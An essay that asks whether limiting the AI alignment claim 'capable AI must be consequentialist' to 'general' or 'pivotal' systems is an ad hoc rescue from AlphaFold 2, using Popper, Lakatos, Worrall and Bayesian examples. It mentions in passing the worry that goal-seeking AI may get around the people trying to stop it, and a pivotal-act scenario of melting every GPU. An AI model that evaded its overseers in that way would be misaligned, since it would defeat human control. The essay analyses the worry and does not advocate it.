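# Are "General" and "Pivotal" Ad Hoc Limits on the Claim That Capable AI Must Be Consequentialist?

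## What the thesis claims and how "general" and "pivotal" limit it

The consequentialism thesis is, roughly, the claim that any cognition good enough at hard problems works by searching for actions that will bring about chosen outcomes. It comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their builders intend. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on this claim, since a system that is good at finding ways to reach an outcome may also find ways around the people trying to stop it. AlphaFold 2 seems to be a counterexample. DeepMind's program predicts the shapes of proteins with an accuracy that often rivals laboratory measurement, which no unaided person can do, yet hardly anyone thinks it wants anything. Defenders of the thesis answer that it only ever concerned "general" systems, or "pivotal" ones, meaning those able to change the course of history.

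### What AlphaFold 2 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Reading the chain is easy, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 uses the chain, the sequences of related proteins and, where they exist, the solved structures of a few relatives. It predicts coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind trained it on structures that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, had released by 30 April 2018, and on the network's own predictions for about 356,000 further sequences. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14, a blind contest on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet made public. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median backbone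 error of 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. In *How is AI impacting science?*, Nielsen (2023) reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in the contest's hardest category, where winners during the 2010s had typically scored between 30 and 50. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped assess the entries, judged many of DeepMind's models essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

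### The thesis in its abstract form

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the AI researcher Richard Ngo began a written debate about how hard alignment is. Ngo suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world far better than humans do but are much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied, in the transcript Ngo and Yudkowsky, that this would overturn his model of the intelligences that present research is likely to discover. He had thought certain problems were about "searching for states that get fed into a result function" and then scoring the result with another function, and he would be astonished to learn that he was wrong.

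Let *a* be something the system could do, *R(a)* the result it predicts from doing *a*, and *S* a function that scores each result. A consequentialist, in the sense of the thesis, finds and outputs an *a* for which *S(R(a))* is high. For a chess engine, *a* is a move, *R(a)* is the position it expects some moves later, after the opponent's replies, and *S* scores how good that position is. Under the equivalent definition in *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, the system does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. The system therefore needs a way to forecast outcomes and a way to rank them, but it can rank them by anything, even the number of paperclips they contain.

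Yudkowsky deliberately kept the wording this bare. He complained that when people heard the more usual terms, they invented slightly different kinds of goal-directed cognition and then said the new kinds did not count.

The name is confusing because "consequentialism" is also the ethical theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The thesis has no moral content. A burglar who plans his break-ins well is a consequentialist in the cognitive sense, and a philosopher can defend the ethical theory without being good at planning.

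Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have since adopted plainer terms. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a destination. Their example of narrow steering is the chess program Stockfish, which steers the board to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. In these terms, AlphaFold 2 seems to predict without steering. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that very strong prediction needs steering, because somebody has to design and carry out experiments. For AlphaFold 2, human structural biologists did that work, spending decades filling the archive from which it learned.

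### Why AlphaFold 2 looks like a counterexample

DeepMind's training procedure rewarded AlphaFold 2 for placing atoms where experiments had found them. Nothing in the published design forecasts how outputting one set of coordinates rather than another would affect the world. In the debate, Yudkowsky illustrated the outward sign of goal-pursuit with a human who gets food in one environment and gets food again in a different one. AlphaFold 2 doesn't show this sign. If a biologist throws away its prediction, the network does not try some other way of getting it accepted.

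AlphaFold 2 arguably searches, but it does not compare the consequences of actions. Jumper and colleagues read out an intermediate structure after each of the network's 48 main blocks, over four passes, which gave them 192 successive guesses at the same protein. On a very hard case, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, they write that the network "searches and rearranges secondary structure elements for many layers" before it settles. The formula can be made to fit if *a* is a candidate structure and *S* is its plausibility, but then *R* has no role, because the candidate is a guess about how things are and the network does not consider what would follow from acting on it. Yudkowsky made the same distinction when Ngo brought up the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. He allowed that it might run small local searches, but said these would have "the epistemic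 nature rather than the planning nature". On that reading, AlphaFold 2's search is also epistemic and does not make it a consequentialist.

A looser reading of "consequentialist" would make the thesis easier to defend. Arbital uses the word *pseudoconsequentialist* for systems that behave as if they chose actions for their effects but contain no explicit forecast, such as natural selection or a program that learned the video game Pong by repeating whatever had won before. Yudkowsky similarly called a cat a "baby consequentialist", because years of small adjustments after catching or missing mice have directed many parts of its brain towards catching them. If being selected for good results were enough, AlphaFold 2 would qualify, because gradient descent, the procedure that nudges a network's parameters towards smaller errors, selected it for accuracy. So would an air conditioner, which the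 Arbital entry gives as an example of an artefact that people chose for its future effects. Protein prediction could not be a counterexample to a thesis that broad, but the thesis would also fail to distinguish dangerous planners from household appliances. The version worth arguing about still treats *R* as a forecast of what an action brings about, or at least requires behaviour that keeps reaching the same outcome when circumstances change.

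### Two conditionals

With that settled, the thesis comes in two strengths.

The unrestricted thesis is that any system that is superhuman at a demanding task, however narrow, works by searching for actions whose predicted outcomes score well.

The restricted thesis is that if a system is superhuman at some demanding task and also passes a stated level of generality or power, it works by searching for actions whose predicted outcomes score well.

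*H* stands for "is superhuman at some demanding task", *G* for the added condition and *C* for "works by searching for actions". The unrestricted thesis is then *H → C* for every system, and the restricted thesis is *(H and G) → C*. A system with *H* but not *C* refutes the unrestricted thesis, but it refutes the restricted thesis only if it also has *G*. Any counterexample to the restricted thesis is therefore also a counterexample to the unrestricted one. Three cases illustrate how a system can refute only the unrestricted thesis when *G* is read as generality.

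| System | Superhuman at its task? | General? | Searches for actions? | Counterexample to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Yes | No | Yes | Neither thesis |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | No | No | The unrestricted thesis only |
| An imagined AI scientist, expert in every field, that pursues no outcome | Yes | Yes | No | Both |

The restricted thesis implies nothing about narrow systems, including whether they have goals. Stockfish is therefore not evidence for it, and AlphaFold 2 is not evidence against it.

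Taken literally, both conditionals are universal, so one clear exception would refute either of them. Yudkowsky's own claim was looser. When Ngo summarised him as holding that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need" a general and flexible search, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across the whole space of possible designs. He was concerned with the first systems that present methods would find. His analogy was that somebody could in principle build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, yet the first red-car driver that gradient descent finds will almost certainly drive blue cars too. He uses "by default" repeatedly in the transcript. With that hedge, each conditional means something like "nearly always, for systems built in the obvious ways", and a single exception lowers confidence in the thesis without refuting it. The hedge is separate from "general"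 and "pivotal", and would weaken the unrestricted thesis just as much as the restricted one.

### What "general" limits

The word "general" limits the thesis to systems that perform well across many unfamiliar domains. Ngo asked Yudkowsky what, in his model, separates human-level chess players from human-level colonisers of the galaxy. Part of Yudkowsky's answer was "domain generality", which a mind gets by learning new domains. For example, humans worked out how to breathe underwater and fly into space, though natural selection never trained them to do either.

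Arbital gives an everyday example of reasoning across domains. A chess move helps win a game, the game helps win a tournament, and the prize money rents a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. A person can follow this whole chain, but a chess engine predicts only what happens on the board. An AI that could learn many domains and reason along such chains would begin to be a consequentialist about the real world, and the word "general" limits the thesis to systems of this kind.

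Limited by "general", the thesis is still a claim about cognition. It says that if a system is competent across a wide range of problems, it produces that competence through consequentialist reasoning. Whether this is true doesn't depend on whether AI could hurt anyone. Defenders of the thesis argue that many different hard problems share an underlying structure, so one reusable way of solving them is easier to find than a separate trick for each.

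### What "pivotal" limits

A pivotal act is an act large enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky introduced the idea through a scenario in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and can scale to dangerous levels. He expected that only a few actors would have it for the first three months to two years, at best. Within that time, somebody would have to use an AGI to stop everyone else from scaling one up to the point where it killed everybody. His usual example is building self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He offered this as a measure of the power required and said he did not intend to do it.

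Ngo proposed gentler candidates, such as monitoring every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to cooperate, or producing demonstrations of the danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought monitoring that strict was politically impossible. He thought the demonstrations amounted to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to attempt alignment.

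The pivotal qualifier sorts AIs by what they could do to the world, not by how they think, so it helps identify which systems matter for survival. For example, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about an AI that proves theorems far beyond human ability but has no goals in the real world. Yudkowsky granted that such a machine might well be possible. He thought it would need some outer framework to direct its search for proofs, as in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, but his model of intelligence did not require it to be agentic. However, he knew of no pivotal act that consists of proving a theorem. If, say, aliens had promised a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture (a famous problem in number theory), he would have turned to that line of research at once.

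The theorem prover is pivotal in the world with the aliens but not in the actual world, though its internal workings are identical in both. So knowing that a system is pivotal is not enough to tell whether it searches for actions.

A defender who wants to draw a conclusion about a system's cognition from its pivotal power needs the further premise that, in the actual world, any system able to perform a pivotal act must also be general. That premise and the "general" version of the restricted thesis together imply that superhuman pivotal systems are consequentialists. Without the premise, the "general" version could be true even if a narrow machine with no goals performed a pivotal act.

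Yudkowsky treated the premise as something that could turn out false. When Ngo asked him what separates protein folding from designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into a computer, Yudkowsky called the question a possible crux. He said that if the second task didn't pose a different kind of challenge, people could perhaps do it safely with "AlphaFold 3", then a hypothetical successor, which would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2. He did not believe that they could. He also did not rule out a nanotechnology designer that works as a beaver builds dams, by specialised skill without general learning, saying "Perhaps, but not by default".

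The two qualifiers therefore lead to different replies to AlphaFold 2. Someone who appeals to generality is defending the claim about minds and denies that it ever covered a protein predictor. Someone who appeals to pivotal power can concede more, even that goalless superhuman systems are common, and still maintain that none of them can prevent the catastrophe. Without the further premise, they are defending a conclusion about danger rather than the claim about minds.

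### A step or a gradient

Even when the meaning of its qualifier is settled, the restricted thesis leaves open whether goal-pursuit appears suddenly or gradually as systems become more general. Suppose a laboratory builds five models, each competent in more fields than the one before, and has each run a greenhouse for a season in which suppliers fail and pumps break. On the step form of the thesis, goal-pursuit appears only past a threshold. The first four models might answer questions about horticulture very well but give up at the first broken pump, while the fifth gets around that obstacle and every later one. On the gradient form, goal-pursuit rises steadily with general capability. The first model might recover from one setback in ten, the second from three, the third from five, and so on.

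Soares stated the step form most directly in notes he added to the debate on 12 September 2021. He described AI at the time as shallow, meaning that it relied on vast numbers of memorised patterns. He expected a "phase shift" that would not come until systems could make plans "sufficiently deep and laserlike to do scary stuff". By "laserlike" he meant that the parts of a plan reinforce one another and keep it on target when something gets in the way.

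Ngo said that causal impact on the world comes in degrees, and that good science takes much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the facilities needed to have any. Making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century, he said, would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million. Ngo accepted the point but added that the ability to reason about affecting the world in order to reach goals is itself something "you can have a little bit of", and that how much a system has might depend on its training data. Yudkowsky's vaccine comparison suggests a threshold. But he also spoke of humans as containing "fragments of consequentialism", and thought that human departures from the ideal were already starting to subside at the level of an Einstein or a von Neumann, which sounds much more like a matter of degree.

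The step and gradient forms of the thesis differ in what counts as evidence against them. If the step form is right, a fairly general system that shows no sign of pursuing goals may be below the threshold, so its passivity does not count against the thesis. On the gradient form, each more general generation of systems should pursue its targets slightly more persistently than the last, so the absence of such an increase would count against it.

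## How Popper and Lakatos separate fair restrictions from ad hoc ones

Adding "general" to the consequentialism thesis means that AlphaFold 2 no longer counts as a possible counterexample. This may be a legitimate narrowing of the kind scientists often make, or just a way to protect the claim by excluding whatever contradicts it. The best-known tests for telling the two apart come from the philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos.

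### Popper's rule about testability

For Popper, a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. He called the statements that describe such observations the theory's potential falsifiers. But in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) conceded that no observation can force people to give up a theory. They can add a hypothesis that explains the result away, change a definition, doubt the experimenter or doubt the theorist's competence.

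None of these moves breaks a law of logic, so Popper proposed rules of method to limit them. Under his rules, supporters may add an auxiliary hypothesis, meaning an extra assumption, only if it makes the theory more testable, so that the theory rules out more than it did before. One of his examples of an acceptable addition was Pauli's exclusion principle, which bars two electrons in an atom from sharing the same quantum state. Critics who call arguments about AI risk unfalsifiable are appealing to much the same standard.

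Popper had a separate rule for definitions. People may change a definition openly, but they must then examine the result afresh as a new theory. He forbade "surreptitious alterations of usage", such as using "capable" for any superhuman skill before AlphaFold 2 and only for broad competence afterwards without acknowledging the change.

Every restriction, even a good one, makes a theory less testable by reducing the number of potential falsifiers. Only general (or pivotal) systems can refute the restricted thesis, so a defender who retreats to it from the unrestricted thesis seems to break the rule about testability. The restriction can still be fair if it was part of the theory all along, because then nobody has retreated, or if it adds new testable consequences that make up for the ones it removes.

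A textbook example shows how a restriction can do that. Suppose people believe that all bread is nourishing, and then a village falls ill after eating its bread. Making an exception for that batch removes the counterexample but adds nothing to the claim. Making an exception for bread made from grain with a certain fungus also implies that investigators will find the fungus in the village's grain, and that infected grain from elsewhere will make people ill.

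### Lakatos and the series of theories

Lakatos thought Popper's standards were too harsh on real science. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts in a way that Newtonian mechanics could not explain. They kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one, and Lakatos thought they were right to.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. A programme is a series of theories with a shared *hard core*, which its supporters have decided not to give up. A *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which they are free to change, surrounds the core. The core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These imply nothing about the night sky without assumptions about the number, positions and masses of the planets.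 When a prediction fails, it follows only that there is a mistake in the core or the belt, and the programme's supporters look for it in the belt.

Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its successive versions predict surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their predictions keep turning out false. Newton's programme was progressive when Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. Lakatos considered Marxism degenerating. He said its early predictions were bold and wrong, and that Marxists explained each failure afterwards. For instance, they used a theory of imperialism to explain why workers' living standards had risen.

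This gives "ad hoc" more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out three senses defined by Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked in Lakatos's framework, and Lakatos used a very similar list. A change to a theory can be:

- *empty*, because it has no testable consequences that the previous version lacked;
- *unconfirmed*, because it has new consequences but none has yet proved correct;
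- *arbitrary*, because it does not fit the programme's own plan for developing its belt.

A change to a theory can be testable and still arbitrary. If someone restricted the consequentialism thesis to neural networks with an odd number of layers, researchers could easily test it, but nothing in the theory gives a reason for the restriction. So even if "general" and "pivotal" have testable consequences, it still matters whether the argument for the thesis calls for those restrictions.

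### What to do with an awkward polyhedron

Lakatos had earlier studied restrictions of scope in mathematics. His *Proofs and Refutations* is a dialogue in which a teacher and a class discuss a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always two. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

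One response, *monster-barring*, is to redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one. Another, *exception-barring*, is to keep the definition but limit the conjecture, say to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Lakatos preferred *lemma-incorporation*, which means finding the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and making that step a condition of the theorem. In the proof the class is using, the French mathematician Cauchy imagined the polyhedron as made of rubber, removed one face and stretched the rest flat. This fails for the hollow cube because it has two separate surfaces. The improved theorem covers only polyhedra that can be flattened this way, and the proof now explains why the hollow cube was an exception.

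Restricting a claim can empty it of content or exclude cases where it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos notes that a cautious enough mathematician ends up with a tautology, that the formula holds for all the polyhedra for which it holds. A ban on tunnels would also exclude a cube with a square hole drilled right through it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces (two of them ring-shaped), so the total is still 2. Mathematicians eventually did better by finding a more general law, that each tunnel in a single closed surface lowers the total by two if the faces have no holes in them. Someone content with banning tunnels would have had no reason to look for this law.

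Defenders of the consequentialism thesis have the same options. They could declare that AlphaFold 2 does not really perform cognition, which would be monster-barring, or that the thesis holds for everything except narrow systems, which would be exception-barring. Incorporating a lemma would take more work, because they would have to find which step in the argument that hard problems require a search over outcomes fails for protein folding, and show that it holds when a system is general.

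### Neptune, Vulcan and collective amnesia

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newtonian mechanics predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws but dropped the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet. They worked out where another planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy, and in 1846 observers found Neptune.

Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, points out that this hypothesis was ad hoc in the everyday sense, because Adams and Le Verrier introduced it to remove one anomaly and used its details to construct the hypothesis. It was still one of the great successes of Newtonian theory, because it implied the existence of a planet that astronomers could look for.

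Le Verrier explained Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers searched for it during eclipses and found nothing. Worrall uses Neptune and Vulcan to correct Popper's emphasis on testability. Vulcan was just as testable as Neptune, so testability cannot explain why only Neptune counts as a success. The thesis therefore deserves consideration if a defender makes "general" precise enough to test, but it gets no credit until it passes some of the tests.

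Worrall's example of a nearly pure empty change comes from Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that a comet from Jupiter had passed close to the Earth in biblical times, parting the Red Sea and bringing down the walls of Jericho. Other literate cultures of the period should have recorded disasters on that scale, and several did not. Velikovsky explained that the trauma had caused "collective amnesia" in some cultures. These were exactly the cultures that had left good records with no mention of a catastrophe, and nothing else identified them as amnesiac. "General" would have the same defect if the only sign that a system was not general enough was that it did not pursue goals.

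### A famous example that went wrong

Popper's own example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis turned out to be much less clear-cut. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a medium, the ether, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms of equal length and compared them on their return, but did not find the expected difference. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this hypothesis "had no falsifiable consequences" and merely restored agreement with experiment.

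In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that it did have some. Let the two arms have lengths *L₁* and *L₂*, and let *v* be the speed of the apparatus through the ether and *c* the speed of light. If the contraction is the only correction, the difference between the two travel times is

2(*L₁* − *L₂*) / (*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)).

With equal arms this is always zero, as Michelson and Morley found. With unequal arms it should change whenever *v* does, and *v* changes as the Earth turns and orbits the Sun. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike published an experiment with unequal arms in 1932 and found no such change. So the contraction hypothesis on its own was testable, and Grünbaum held that it had failed the test.

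Popper accepted Grünbaum's correction in a later note, but added that the hypothesis was still less testable than special relativity, so it might illustrate "degrees of adhocness". Laymon (1980), in *Independent Testability*, disputes the correction, arguing that the two experiments differ too little for the second to be an independent test. A hypothesis that looks like an excuse may still have consequences that nobody has worked out, and the same could be true of "general" and "pivotal".

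### A fair limit of scope

In these cases, people added hypotheses to a theory. A closer parallel to "general" is the way physicists now limit Newtonian mechanics to speeds well below that of light (and to weak gravity and objects much larger than atoms). Hardly anyone calls this limit ad hoc, even though Newton didn't state it and physicists adopted it after his theory had run into problems.

Limiting Newton's laws to low speeds is fair because the limit comes from relativity, which also implies how large the error will be on either side of it. A body's momentum is *mv* multiplied by 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), rather than just *mv*, as Newton thought. This factor differs from 1 by 5 parts in a billion at 30 kilometres a second, the speed of the Earth in its orbit, and by 15 per cent at half the speed of light. Physicists can also measure a body's speed without first checking whether it obeys Newton's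 laws.

Worrall describes a similar relation between Newton and Galileo. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the centre of the Earth, so it increases slightly during a fall. It increases by less than 2 parts in 100,000 between the top of the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the ground. Newton's theory therefore explains both why Galileo's law works for falls from towers and why it would fail for a drop from the height of the Moon.

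To match the Newtonian case, a defender of the consequentialism thesis would need a theory from which the limit follows, ideally one that implies how goal-pursuit changes as a system becomes more general. The gradient form of the thesis is closer to this than the step form, because a step without a stated location lacks what made the low-speed limit so informative. Newton's equations survived as an approximation, but the claim that they hold at all speeds was false. If anyone did once assert the unrestricted thesis, a well-founded limit would likewise leave that assertion refuted.

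### Why the date is evidence but not decisive

Popper and Lakatos at first treated a prediction as novel only if the fact was unknown, or expected to be false, when the theorist constructed the theory. This standard, called *temporal novelty*, makes the strength of the evidence depend on when the fact became known. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein published general relativity, so by this standard explaining it would not support the theory. But Einstein had not designed the theory to fit Mercury's orbit, and most physicists found the result impressive.

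Zahar used this case to argue for a different standard, which Worrall developed further. Evidence has *use-novelty* if the theorist did not use it in building the theory, however old it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on prediction explains, Worrall's mature view depends more on whether the evidence was needed to fix one of the theory's free parameters than on what the theorist was thinking. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't imply a wavelength for the yellow light of a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern supports the specific wavelength only if there are separate grounds for believing that light is a wave, and it does not support the wave theory itself. If the physicist then uses the wavelength to predict the result of a different experiment, a successful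 prediction supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

The level of generality at which goal-pursuit begins could be a free parameter of this kind. If a defender sets that level just above AlphaFold 2 because AlphaFold 2 lacks goals, then AlphaFold 2 cannot count as support for the restricted thesis, but the next system above that level can still test it. If that system also lacks goals and the defender raises the level again, the defender is adjusting the parameter to fit each counterexample.

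The date of a qualifier helps show whether its author added it to handle a particular case. A limit published in 2008 cannot be a response to a program from 2020, but it could be a response to something older, such as the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but has no goals. An early limit may also be so vague that people can stretch it to fit each new case. A late date isn't conclusive either, because the author may only have spelled out what the argument implied from the start. The low-speed limit on Newton's mechanics, for example, is a fair restriction that would fail any test based on dates alone.

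### An example with invented numbers

We can use Bayesian probability to work out how much an exempted counterexample should change anyone's mind. Let *F* be the observation that a narrow system predicts protein structures at a superhuman level without planning. We will compare three theories: the unrestricted thesis; the restricted thesis, taken here to mean that capability is linked to goal-pursuit in general systems but not in narrow ones; and a rival that denies any such link. The numbers below are invented.

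The unrestricted thesis gives *F* a probability of 0.05, which is not zero because the thesis holds only "by default". The rival thesis gives *F* 0.7, since a rival theorist might still have doubted that anyone would solve protein folding so soon. The restricted thesis gives *F* 0.6. It strictly implies nothing about narrow systems, but someone who expects searching for actions to be useful on hard problems might be slightly more surprised than a rival theorist to see a narrow system do without that search.

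Bayes' theorem multiplies each theory's earlier probability by the probability of *F* under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows this for someone who began with no preference and for someone who began by believing the unrestricted thesis.

| Theory | Probability of *F* | No preference: before | After | Believer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted thesis | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
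| Restricted thesis | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rival | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The evidence lowers the odds of the unrestricted thesis against the rival by a factor of 0.7/0.05, or 14, but lowers those of the restricted thesis by a factor of only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. The restricted thesis becomes more probable in both cases, but only because the unrestricted thesis loses most of its probability to the other two. The restricted thesis gains nothing relative to the rival. Deciding between the restricted thesis and the rival requires evidence about general systems, where their predictions differ.

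The believer's columns also show what an ad hoc rescue would do. After seeing *F*, the believer should put the restricted thesis at 0.2 and the rival at 0.7. Suppose the believer instead announces that "capable" always meant "general", and moves the whole 0.6 from the unrestricted thesis to the restricted one before updating. AlphaFold 2 then lowers the restricted thesis only from 0.7 to 0.67, and the rival ends at 0.33. Whether this move is legitimate depends on what the believer really thought beforehand, and dated statements are some of the best evidence of that.

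But everyone now knows about AlphaFold 2, so *F* has a probability of 1 and strictly speaking cannot raise or lower the probability of any other claim. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and one of them, Colin Howson, suggested using the probabilities people would have had if they hadn't known the evidence. These are hard to reconstruct honestly, though, and a defender writing today may well find 0.6 more natural than they would have in 2015.

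### Objections to the criteria

The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, argued that an observation can test a hypothesis only together with other assumptions. AlphaFold 2 counts against the unrestricted thesis only if protein folding is a demanding task in the relevant sense and the network does not contain a hidden search for actions. A defender could deny either assumption and keep the thesis without adding the restriction "general". Lakatos accepted this argument and concluded that people should compare the further predictions that follow from each way of explaining the failure. For example, someone who believes that AlphaFold 2 contains a hidden search should expect researchers who study its internal workings to find it.

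Grünbaum also attacked Popper's idea that a good change makes a theory rule out more. Before 1846, the accepted version of Newtonian astronomy implied that there was no planet beyond Uranus, while Adams and Le Verrier's version implied that there was one. Each ruled out something the other allowed, so neither had more content. Worrall agrees, and instead judges a change by how much more the evidence supports the new theory, not counting the data used to build it. But Grünbaum's point does not help the restricted thesis, because that thesis follows from the unrestricted one, so the loss of content is well defined in this case.

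The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's theory of research programmes gives no point at which anyone must abandon a programme, since a degenerating one can always recover. Copernicus's theory implied small yearly shifts in the positions of stars, but astronomers did not measure one until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published it. If a theory can be vindicated after that long, almost any stubbornness is defensible. Lakatos replied that people may stay with a programme that has fallen behind as long as they keep a public record of its successes and failures and admit that it is behind. By that standard, someone who expects the decisive evidence to arrive only with transformative AI may keep believing the restricted thesis, but cannot count the wait as support for it.

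The oldest doubt is whether predicting a fact supports a hypothesis any more than accommodating it does. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impressed "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data adds no support in itself. He thought that people who do so usually have some other reason for the hypothesis, and that this reason provides the extra support. Howson gave a simple example of data strongly supporting a hypothesis designed to fit them. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, finds that 30 per cent are black, and concludes that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black.

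Patrick Maher used a coin-tossing thought experiment to argue that successful predictions deserve extra weight. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰, and this person far more likely has a reliable method. Marc Lange then changed the example so that the tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. The two people then seem about equally trustworthy, since anyone can see the pattern.

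Lange's version suggests that dates matter little if outsiders can check for themselves that a theory is coherent, but if they can't, a successful prediction is some assurance that the author did not adjust the theory to fit the evidence. Peter Lipton similarly argued that a theorist under pressure to accommodate awkward evidence may fudge the theory without noticing how badly the new piece fits. For example, when chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, supporters of phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release) suggested that it had negative weight. The argument for the consequentialism thesis is informal and its key words can be stretched, so outsiders can't easily see whether "general" belongs in it. Dates therefore matter more here than they would in physics. But Keynes's point also holds, so stating the limit late does no harm if the argument required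 it from the beginning.

Some philosophers have given up on the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on prediction reports the view that scientists change their minds about which hypotheses are ad hoc, and judge them partly by taste, so there may be little use in a theory of the matter. The label does less harm when people break it up into questions with separate answers. For "general" and "pivotal" there are four:

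1. **Was the limit stated earlier?** If defenders published it before AlphaFold 2 and similar systems appeared, they did not invent it to deal with them. If they published it afterwards, the other three questions carry more of the weight.
2. **Does it follow from the theory?** The argument that capable minds search for actions should itself give a reason why narrow systems can do without such a search, as relativity gives a reason why Newton's equations work at low speeds.
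3. **Can it be measured independently?** Researchers need to be able to tell how general or how powerful a system is without first checking whether it pursues goals.
4. **Does it predict anything new?** The limited thesis should imply something about general systems that its rivals do not, and that people can check while the answer is still unknown.

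## The view that the limits follow from the theory

Yudkowsky, Soares and those who agree with them think a mind needs to search over outcomes because the world is complicated and keeps producing situations the mind has not met before. A narrow problem may lack those features, so the reasoning behind the thesis also implies where it stops applying. On this view, "general" would be a limit like the low-speed limit on Newton's laws, rather than a special exception for programs like AlphaFold 2.

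### Why a rulebook is not enough

In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested that following rules might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is then so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His answer was that "when you pump a simple goal through complicated reality you get complicated behaviors". In the notation *S(R(a))*, the score *S* can be as simple as whether there is food at the end of the day. But the result *R* depends on weather, prey, rivals and much else, so the actions that score well keep changing and follow no simple pattern.

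Yudkowsky said that people write regulations when they don't trust a bureaucrat to reason honestly about how to reach a goal. The rule writers work out which actions would lead to the goal, and the bureaucrat carries them out. For a rulebook to do as well as someone who observes the world and plans, it would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo agreed that this makes consequentialism valuable.

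Suppose a lorry driver makes a 20-day journey, and each day brings a breakdown, a flooded road, a difficult border official or no trouble. If the right response depends on everything that has happened so far, a complete rulebook has to cover 4²⁰ possible journeys, or about 1.1 trillion. A driver who understands engines, roads and officials only has to deal with the 20 days that actually occur.

In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with two people who have just moved to a new town (*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*). Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been and find a way around rush-hour traffic. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, describes what Beth has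 as a "world-model plus a plan-searching engine embodying an outcome evaluator". The world-model supplies *R* and the evaluator supplies *S*, so Beth drives as a consequentialist in the sense of the thesis.

### Where memorised patterns suffice

Alice's method works as long as she only goes to places on her list. Similarly, a narrow AI can learn enough patterns in training to handle nearly every case it will meet, if its domain stays fixed and its builders have plenty of examples. AlphaFold 2 gets the same kind of input every time, it had decades of solved structures to learn from, and proteins don't change shape in response to its predictions.

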